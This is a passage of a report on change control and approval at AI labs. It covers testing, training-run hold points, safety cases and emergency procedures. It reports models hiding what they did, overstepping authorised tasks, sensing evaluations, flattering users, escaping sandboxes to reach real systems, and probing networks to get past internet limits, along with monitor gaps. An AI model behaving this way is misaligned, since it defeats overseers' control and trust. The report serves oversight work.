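The remedy that takes the least effort is for the lab to set refusal criteria before it sees the results. In the example record, the head of safety refused the first version because 9 failures in 200 trials exceeded a limit of 4. Refusing is easier for an approver who applies a published limit, because they don't have to defend a personal opinion against a senior colleague. The PCAOB's staff similarly treat the threshold for investigation as part of what makes a financial review precise. However, teams will work towards the limit, and no list covers a danger nobody has thought of. Meeting the criteria should therefore permit approval but not require it.

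Requiring written reasons used to make careless approval harder, because someone who had not read the request would struggle to explain the decision. A language model can now write a convincing explanation in seconds. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) makes this argument about academic papers, where reviewers long took polished prose as a sign of careful work, and proposes that reviewers now largely ignore the writing. It is an opinion piece, but its reasoning applies equally to approvals. A lab should ask approvers for details that someone else can check, such as which transcripts they read, which test they had rerun and with what result, and which finding came closest to making them refuse.

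Refusal rates are easy to collect and worth checking, since the FCA found that some boards rejected no major change all year. They are hard to interpret when decisions are rare. A conscientious board that would refuse 5% of proposals still has a 60% chance of refusing none of the ten it sees in a year. Counting the requests that approvers return for more work or approve with conditions provides more information. A lab should not set a target for refusals, because approvers would meet it by rejecting something harmless.

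Seeded faults directly measure whether approvers check what they approve, which the other remedies only encourage. Someone outside the approval chain submits requests with a deliberate flaw, such as a test report for the wrong version, and counts how many the approvers catch. Airport security services test screeners in much the same way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of luggage. The method also measures the correlation between two approvers' misses. If each misses 20 of 50 seeded requests and they miss 14 of the same ones, both miss 28%, so *r* is 0.5. Fifty requests give only a rough estimate, since a measured miss rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 55%.

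The pipeline must be unable to release a seeded request, or an approver who wrongly approved one could cause a real accident. Seeding suits Tiers 2 and 3 better than Tier 4, because a false request for a frontier training run would waste weeks of the board's time and would probably fool nobody. For Tier 4 decisions, a lab could adapt the auditors' method and have a separate group decide from the same evidence without knowing the first group's decision.

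Approvers who lack time could review fewer requests in more depth. An approver with ten hours a week can give 40 requests 15 minutes each, or five requests two hours each. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output. But in their data, reviewing a smaller share of changes did not by itself make the remaining reviews deeper. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell by about a quarter, but the total grew so fast that the proportion of reviewed pull requests with a comment still dropped from about 44% to 31%. A lab would have to cut the number of requests per approver, and keep cutting it as the total volume rises.

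The evidence for all of these remedies is indirect. The PCAOB prescribes repeating a review to test it, but its staff did not measure whether managers then review more carefully. The FCA recorded rejection rates without trying to change them, and He and colleagues watched a company reduce human review for reasons of capacity. None of them introduced a remedy in some teams and compared the results with teams that did not have it. A large lab could run that comparison on its Tier 2 approvals by giving half of the approvers fixed refusal criteria and sending both halves seeded requests. It would need about 150 seeded requests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 25%.

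## Independent testing before release

Even a careful approver relies on other people's test results, so change control also has rules for testing. Companies developed those rules for programs that give the same answer every time, but an AI model may answer the same question differently on each attempt.

### Testing a billing program

A company that changes its billing program first needs a safe place to run the new version. Developers usually write code in one environment, meaning a set of machines with its own data and settings. Testers run the program in a second environment that resembles the live system but isn't connected to the ledger or to customers, so if a faulty version produces wrong invoices, no customer receives them.

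The testers compare the results with requirements written beforehand. If the contract grants the 2% discount to customers who use more than a billion tokens in a month, the testers try usage just below, exactly at and just above a billion, and work out by hand what each invoice should be. They also repeat older tests, known as regression tests, because a change to discounts can break the tax calculation.

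In user acceptance testing, someone who will use the program tries it on ordinary work and decides whether to accept it. A billing manager, for example, might know that older contracts count usage by the year. If nobody told the developer, the developer's own tests will not catch the error in how the program bills those contracts.

Before release, the team also writes a rollback plan, which specifies how to restore the old version, who can order the rollback and which problems would justify it. The plan also has to cover correcting any invoices that customers have already received, because restoring the old program does not fix them. Once the new version is live, someone other than the person who installed it checks that it is the version the testers examined.

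### Knight Capital

In August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a technician missed one server when installing new code and nobody checked the work. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. The SEC issued that order under a rule on brokers' access to the markets, not under Sarbanes-Oxley. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

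Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code for its order router, which splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, which had once switched Power Peg on.

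Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, nothing would have stopped the function if an order had activated it.

Technicians began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and one of them failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

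The new code worked, so better testing of it would not have prevented this. Checking one server at random after the release would have had a seven in eight chance of finding nothing wrong. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a simple double-check could have identified the missed server and averted the loss. The hash comparison described earlier would also identify a missed server, if it covers every machine.

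Knight also missed a warning. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Then the attempt to roll back made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, but customers' orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. The old version had been safe only with the old orders. A lab could make a similar mistake by restoring last month's model but keeping this month's system prompt and tools, a combination nobody has tested. It should restore a complete earlier manifest, and rehearse doing so under current conditions.

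### What changes when the product is a model

Testers of a billing program can check an invoice against the contract, but no document gives the correct answer to everything a user might ask a chatbot. Labs instead test for a list of known concerns, which cannot cover faults that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), invented facts, health questions, compliance with restrictions and unintended communication between agents.

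Even known concerns are harder to test in a model because its answers to the same request can vary. A program that calculates one invoice correctly will calculate identical invoices correctly, but a model that answers a request safely once may answer it harmfully the next time. If a model gives no harmful answers in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user made one request of the tested kind every week, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 1.5 million harmful answers a week.

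A team can also pass by repeating the test until it gets a lucky result. The example record in the previous section allowed at most 4 failures in 200 trials, or 2%. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would pass about 28% of the time, and a team that ran the test three times would have about a 63% chance of at least one pass. The record should therefore include every run, and evaluators should combine the results of all runs on the same version.

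Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them because engineers had programmed it to. Language models don't need to be programmed to do this. They may notice clues such as an artificial task or an implausible company name. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. He argued that similar test scores from one model to the next should therefore be less reassuring over time. Signs of awareness don't prove that awareness made a model behave better, but they weaken the assumption that it will behave the same way after release.

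Even an honest pass applies only to situations like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Yet Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations. The two set-ups differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But an approver who saw only one result would wrongly predict which model was less likely to overstep its limits in the other set-up.

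### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged rash decisions. A week later the company published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *2nd May 2025* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

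| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| Expert testing | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
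| A/B test | The reactions of a small number of users, compared with the existing version | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the launch process did not include one | None |

OpenAI then had to choose between the good scores and its testers' doubts. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It wrote only "we decided", and did not say who approved the release or whether any tester could have refused.

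The A/B test was the closest equivalent to user acceptance testing, but unlike the billing manager's test, it shared a bias with the model's training. It partly measured how often users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The update had also added those ratings to the reward signals in training, and OpenAI acknowledged that they can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. If staff had matched each rule with a launch test, they would have found that sycophancy had no test. They had also tested several of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

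The rollback went better than Knight's. The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But the rollback could not reverse anything people had already done on the model's advice.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. It did not specify in these promises who would give the approval or how strong testers' concerns would have to be to stop a launch.

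OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A reviewer using the four-tier scheme would probably have made the same assumption and put the update in Tier 2, where one manager outside the team could approve it. A lab should therefore raise the tier for any update that reaches hundreds of millions of people, even if the expected change is small. OpenAI has since concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Its *Deployment safety* web page, which collects its safety documents, includes separate entries for incremental updates in October 2026.

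### The release that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal could not identify them in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

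The model had also improved by becoming less "lazy" when a task became difficult. Mint described this as a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. Comparing each score with the previous version's reveals a decline like this, even if the average has improved. Regression tests are especially useful for models because they don't need a full specification. Evaluators only have to decide whether the new version is worse than the old one on something that matters. These tests give less protection against a slow decline, so evaluators should also compare each version with a fixed minimum standard.

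In this case OpenAI refused to release a product because of safety results, even though it was better in other ways, which it had not done with GPT-4o. The decision was easier in one respect because the evidence included worse scores as well as testers' impressions. It also came after months of public scrutiny of incidents at the company, so this one refusal doesn't show whether the launch process had improved.

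Nearly two months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. In the summary that thezvi quoted, OpenAI said the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The fault may have become milder, or OpenAI may have decided to accept it. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI published the limit it would accept on each test before the results came in.

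### When the test itself causes harm

Financial change control assumes that the test environment is harmless, an assumption that had already failed at Knight. The SEC found that in October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks was still using data from a weekend disaster recovery test when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist and made other changes to that system, but did not consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems.

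At Knight, people forgot to separate test data from live trading, but an AI model can also find a connection that nobody knew about. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of real organisations. Cross (2026) counted five such cases in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*. In some incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, models exploited vulnerabilities to escape their isolation. In others, set-up errors had left a route to the internet open although the models had been told they were in a simulation, according to *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a TechRadar article by a manager at a security company.

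Cross also reported an AISI study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The labs' cases lack a total number of tests, so we can't calculate a comparable rate, but they do show that a harmful test can go unnoticed for days. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reported that OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

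Test environments need change control of their own. For each environment, a lab should record the network routes, the passwords and tools the model can reach, and the systems it is allowed to attack. Before the first test, someone who did not build the environment should run a script inside it that tries to reach outside addresses, and confirm that every attempt fails. Any later change, such as opening a connection so researchers can download results, should require a new check.

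Such a script can find a route that staff left open by mistake, but it won't find a vulnerability that nobody knows about. Evaluators also need alerts during the test, a named person who must read them, and the authority to stop the test at once. The plan for stopping the test should also cover outside systems, including whom the lab will notify if the model has reached one.

Labs also make honest mistakes in their tests. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI (2026) corrected health scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra 19 days earlier, because it had misconfigured the evaluations. It had also updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. Without the version control recommended earlier for test suites, an approver could mistake a change in the tests for a change in the model.

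The four-tier scheme needs an adjustment for testing. Until a lab has tested a new model, it often cannot rule out dangerous capabilities, so the model falls into Tier 4. The chief executive and the board's safety committee would then have to approve each test before they had any results to judge. A more practical rule would have them approve the test environment once for each new model, assuming the model will try every action available to it. Evaluators could then run any test there without further approval until someone changes the environment.

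Strict isolation makes tests less realistic. Evaluators can't observe how a model would use the internet if it has no access, and the model may more easily recognise an artificial setting as a test. Labs can reduce this problem with imitation websites and company networks, or by recreating real work. The GPT-6 Astra system card, for instance, has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment on OpenAI's internal coding traffic. If evaluators still need the live internet, the test exposes outsiders to a model that has not yet passed testing, so the lab should require the same approval as for deployment.

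## Approving a training run before and during the run

The approvers of a frontier training run can't examine a finished model, as pre-release testers can, because the model develops during the run. A single approval at the start cannot cover everything that happens over the following months, so the approvers have to revisit their decision at set points.

### Why a run is unlike a software release

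When a training run starts, the approvers have only a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Researchers can often use smaller runs to estimate how well a model will predict text, but they can estimate much less reliably when it will learn a particular skill, such as exploiting a security flaw.

Unlike a program awaiting release, a model in reinforcement learning is already acting, often with tools, so it can do harm during the run.

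Operators often adjust a training run by restarting it after a hardware failure, lowering the learning rate or removing corrupt data. At three adjustments a day, a 120-day run would have 360, too many to send each one to a board for approval. But a few adjustments that look just as small, such as replacing the grader that scores the model's attempts, change what the model learns.

The financial case for finishing a training run grows stronger each day. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour, and so costs $4.8 million a day, or $576 million in total. The money already spent should not affect the lab's decision, because stopping won't bring it back, but the amount left to spend keeps falling. If the finished model would be worth $1 billion, the lab gains $424 million by starting the run, but $952 million by continuing it on day 110, when only $48 million is left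 to spend. An approver who puts the cost of a risk at $500 million would refuse the run at the start and accept the same risk on day 110. A lab should therefore write down before launch what would make it stop the run, and schedule the first reviews early, when stopping costs least.

### A procedure in stages

A hold point is a stage that a process may not pass without a fresh approval. The term is used in nuclear construction, where US quality rules forbid work to continue past certain inspections until a designated representative consents. An inspector there can check a weld against its specification, but a lab can check a half-trained model only against its forecast. The forecast therefore has to be precise enough that the model's results could show it was wrong.

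| Stage | What the approvers decide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Whether to start, and how far the run may go before the first hold point | Forecasts of capability, containment and security |
| Hold point | Whether to go on to the next one | Tests of the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and the log of incidents and adjustments |
| Variation | Whether the run may exceed a stated limit | The reason, and the effect on the three forecasts |
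| Storage | Which weights to keep, where, and who can reach them | Final test results and a security review |
| Internal use | Who may use the model, for what, and with which tools | Tests under the conditions of that use |

The capability forecast should give a range for each test at each hold point. The containment forecast covers what the model could reach if it tried to leave its environment, assuming its capabilities are at the top of that range. The security forecast covers whether an outsider or an employee could steal the weights or tamper with the run.

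Some hold points should fall at set amounts of compute. The allocation software can enforce these by withholding further chips, so the run stops if the decision is late. Other hold points should depend on capability. The lab runs a short automatic test on a checkpoint every few days and holds the run if the score is above a set threshold, however little compute the run has used.

Operators can make routine repairs within the approved limits without asking. They need new approval to add a tool or network connection, introduce a new kind of task, change the grader, weaken monitoring or increase compute. At each hold point, reviewers read the log of smaller adjustments, since together these can make the run different from the one approved.

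A run of this size belongs in the highest tier, so the chief executive and the board's safety committee approve the launch. They could let the head of safety approve each hold point as long as every result stays within the forecast range. If a result fell outside that range, the chief executive and the committee would decide whether to approve the hold point.

### One run from launch to storage

Suppose the $576 million run has hold points after 30 and 60 days. The lab measures hacking skill with 200 tasks and requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves 50% of them. The finished model is forecast to score safely below that threshold.

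| Day | Compute used | Spent | Forecast score and range | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | $144 million | 20% (15–25%) | 22% |
| 60 | 50% | $288 million | 28% (22–34%) | 41% |
| 120 | 100% | $576 million | 36% (28–44%) | |

On day 60 the model scores 41%. The approvers agreed to a run that would score at most 34% by now, but a lab that checked only the 50% mark would continue because the model is still below it. With 200 tasks, a measured 41% is compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 48%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The score rose 19 points when the compute doubled. If the next doubling adds as much, the model will cross the 50% mark around day 83 and finish at 60%. Without another hold point, its last 37 days of training would take place under safeguards designed for a weaker model.

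The lab pauses the run for four days, which costs $19.2 million, about 3% of the budget, if the chips stand idle. Evaluators repeat the test with new tasks and check whether the old ones had leaked into the training data. A security team uses the checkpoint to attack the training environment. The chief executive and the committee then allow the run to continue to day 75, when the score should reach 47% if the trend continues. The run may go further only if the stronger safeguards are working by then. If they aren't, the lab waits and keeps the checkpoint, so it can resume later without repeating the training.

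Someone could still steal the model's weights after the training run ends. A 120-day run that saves a checkpoint every day leaves 120 copies, and the later ones are nearly as capable as the finished model. The storage decision should include a list of the copies staff must delete.

Using a model's weights requires separate approval from storing them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The first approval for internal use should therefore cover only a small group.

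### Early promises to test at multiples of compute

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed something like hold points. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time it doubled effective compute, which is the amount of computing adjusted for better training methods, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Anthropic's policy that year set the interval at a fourfold increase.

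Another post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, supported the shorter interval. It cited research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The risk could therefore change within a threefold increase or less. If a skill grows evenly with each doubling of compute and is complete after a fivefold increase, up to 86% of it could appear between two tests under the fourfold rule, compared with 43% under the twofold rule.

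METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared three early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies typically scheduled tests during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short. A later edition covered 12 developers.

Fixed compute multiples suit pre-training, where compute is the main thing that grows. They are less useful in reinforcement learning, where the danger also depends on the tasks, the tools and the network. None of the pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026 began at a set amount of compute.

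### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI explained its summer pauses in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). The account of the September pause comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, and the account of its end comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

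| What OpenAI stopped | Cause | Condition for resuming | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | The Hugging Face attack | New controls for each workload | One workload at a time |
| After the attack: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | The attack, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
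| Over the same period: the largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
| From 20 September: the affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | An agent in training got past internet restrictions | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break out | 1 October, but never for the affected model |

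Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the July attack reached Hugging Face and four other services. Astra was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, meaning roughly that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI then slowed the model's development, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The capability threshold worked as intended, since the test result changed the rules for Astra's development before its release.

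The August conditions were vague because OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment but did not publish a score that would be enough. Outsiders could not tell whether the large run met a standard on 28 August or whether the company had waited as long as it was willing to. OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new controls used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

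On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, an agent in a training run was looking for information about the author of a blog post. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it probed the network, found a gap in the filtering and, after a successful trial, sent 18 questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert had that priority, staff took at least five times that long to stop the run.

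The agent did no reported damage, let alone the "severe harm" that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI still stopped its other frontier work, which makes sense if other runs relied on the control that had failed. An auditor would reason the same way about a material weakness. OpenAI also gave up the affected model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour, so at least in this case it did not let the money already spent decide the matter.

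The September pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. Its conditions were easier to check than August's. OpenAI had teams of agents attack the training environment, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. The company says it fixed these flaws. It concluded that agents had no route they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or one whose use the monitors would notice too late.

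In the published accounts, OpenAI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reported that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

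OpenAI has since adopted part of a staged procedure. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, described a mandatory alignment test before broader internal use of Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but apparently doesn't have to.

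### Safety cases

On 28 September, during the last pause, OpenAI proposed a written basis for such decisions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI called a "north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

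A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it in terms of deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development too, including training. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, wrote that the argument should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full version could run to hundreds of pages.

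A change ticket records that staff took the required steps, while a safety case has to explain why those steps are enough and state the assumptions its conclusion depends on. For the September run, a ticket might have listed a passed network test and three signatures. In its safety case, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption failed, the company knew which conclusion it could no longer rely on.

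Writing the argument down can also expose a missing step. Suppose containment fails in 1 run in 100 and monitoring misses 1 breach in 10. The chance of an undetected breach is then 1 in 1,000. But detection helps only if somebody stops the run in time. If staff respond too late to 1 alert in 5, the chance of a breach that nobody stops in time is 2.8 in 1,000. That figure is right only if the failures are independent, and a model capable enough to escape may also be better at avoiding monitors.

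In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that the method transfers easily to advanced AI. Safety engineers first draw a boundary around what they are responsible for, and if they draw it too tightly, they never examine some of the risks. They also usually focus on harm from intended use and leave out deliberate attack, but a model that searches for a way out of its environment resembles an attacker already inside the boundary.

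OpenAI's guidelines address part of this problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that, under the guidelines, labs should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack every service a model could touch during training, limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit.

According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior people would review each safety case, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Labs should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model. The three reviewers named are all managers,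 and thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff. He also wanted a model's attempt to break a rule to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which would give approvers at a hold point more evidence than successful breaches alone.

One proposed rule would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This probably would not have helped in September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert and the run still continued for two and a half hours. A safer rule would pause the run unless someone authorized to do so establishes within the time limit that the alert is false.

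The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A lab that followed them would still need separate approvals for pre-training and for each later use of the weights.

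## Emergency changes and other routes with lighter checks

Reviews, tests and hold points take time, and some faults do damage while people wait for approval, so companies keep a faster route for emergencies. Staff are tempted to use it for work that could have waited, and some kinds of change get lighter checks even when there is no emergency.

### The emergency procedure

Suppose the billing program starts charging customers twice at 10 p.m. on the last day of the month, and the invoices go out at midnight. The change advisory board next meets on Thursday. Procedures differ between companies, but a sound one would run roughly as follows, with time limits that are only illustrative:

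1. The engineer on call declares an emergency and opens a record that states the harm and why the normal route is too slow.
2. A small group authorises the work by phone. Two or three people are enough, provided that at least one of them had no part in writing the fix.
3. The engineer receives a privileged account for emergencies, known as a firecall ID, which expires after four hours.
4. The system logs everything the engineer does with the account and sends the log to a separate team.
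5. The engineer tries the fix on a few invoices, checks that she can restore the old version, and releases the fix.
6. She completes the record the next morning. Within five working days, other staff run the full tests, and the usual approver decides whether to keep the fix, replace it or remove it.

The last step makes the route safe to offer because it postpones the normal checks without cancelling them. Under GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026), which replaced the 2024 version in June, an emergency change goes through the same review, testing and approval as a scheduled change, but shortly after release. GAO does not define "shortly" in days, so each organisation has to set its own deadline.

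A company without a route for emergency changes would be worse off. Knight Capital was losing roughly $10 million a minute in August 2012, and at that rate an hour's wait for approval would have cost another $600 million. Staff in that position would break the rules and then have a reason not to record what they did.

### How people abuse it

Most abuse begins with poor planning. Vanderbilt recommends submitting high-risk changes fourteen days ahead, so an engineer who forgot to do so can avoid the wait by calling the change urgent. The University of Central Florida's rule against this, mentioned earlier, is hard to enforce because the work has often become urgent by the time anyone asks. A reviewer can check when the team first knew about the need. If the ticket for the underlying problem is three weeks old and nothing has happened since, the change is urgent because the team missed a deadline.

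The later approval can also become a formality. By the time the reviewer sees the fix, it may have run for a week without trouble, and rejecting it would mean removing something that works. One remedy is to make the fix expire unless somebody approves it by a deadline. This could be dangerous for a safety fix, because expiry would bring back the original fault. If nobody approves a safety fix in time, the system should leave it in place and alert a senior manager.

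Temporary access tends to remain open after the emergency ends. GAO warns that emergency changes often involve tools that grant much broader access than staff normally need, and that activating an emergency account may bypass the usual account management. If nobody closes the account, an engineer can keep changing the live system alone. Setting the account to expire automatically prevents this more reliably than reminding someone to close it.

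Finally, an engineer who repairs the live program directly may forget to make the same repair in the main branch of the code, so the fix never goes through normal testing. The pipeline builds the next release from that branch, so the release removes the repair without warning and customers again pay twice. The later review should therefore confirm that the fix works and that it is in the main branch.

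### What auditors look for

Auditors following GAO's manual first check that the organisation has defined what an emergency change is and who may authorise one. They then inspect a selection of emergency changes from the period. For emergency access, they look for a complete list of the people who may use emergency accounts, the conditions that justify using one, and the tasks it allows. They also watch staff obtain emergency access, to see whether practice matches the written procedure, and inspect the records of some past uses. GAO expects managers or security administrators to review the logs of emergency changes periodically and confirm that every change has been tested and has received final approval.

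A sample of tickets marked "emergency" can't include a change that has no ticket. The auditor should therefore also start from the log of the emergency accounts and look for the matching tickets. If the log lists 46 uses and the ticketing system has tickets for only 41 of them, the other five need an explanation.

### The emergency share of all changes

Managers can also track the share of changes that are emergencies. The figures below are invented. In this example, someone outside the requesting teams has read each record and assigned the reason.

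| Reason for the emergency change | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, supplier failure or other outside event | 36 | 30 |
| Repair of a recent change that failed | 6 | 18 |
| Planned work that was late | 6 | 24 |
| All emergency changes | 48 | 72 |
| All changes | 1,200 | 800 |
| Emergency share | 4% | 9% |

Emergency changes more than doubled as a share of all changes, but their number rose by only half. The rest of the increase in the share came from a fall in ordinary changes, which a freeze on new releases may have caused. If there had been 1,200 changes in the second quarter, the share would have been 6%.

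The reasons for the emergency changes are more informative than the total. Outside events became slightly less common. Late work quadrupled, which is the abuse the manager is looking for. Repairs of failed changes tripled, which suggests that testing has got worse, but the engineers were right to use the emergency route for them. Without the breakdown, a manager might have told everyone to declare fewer emergencies and so slowed the repairs.

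A rising share of emergency changes can be good news if staff have begun to record fixes they used to make without documenting them. A low share does not prove discipline, since engineers can label late work as a standard change or leave out the record. The share also depends on which changes the lab counts, so it should be calculated separately for each tier. Adding 2,000 small Tier 1 jobs to the second quarter's total would cut the share from 9% to 2.6% with no change in anyone's behaviour. Small counts also vary by chance, so a lab that averages five emergencies a quarter will have nine or more in about one quarter in fifteen, even if nothing has changed.

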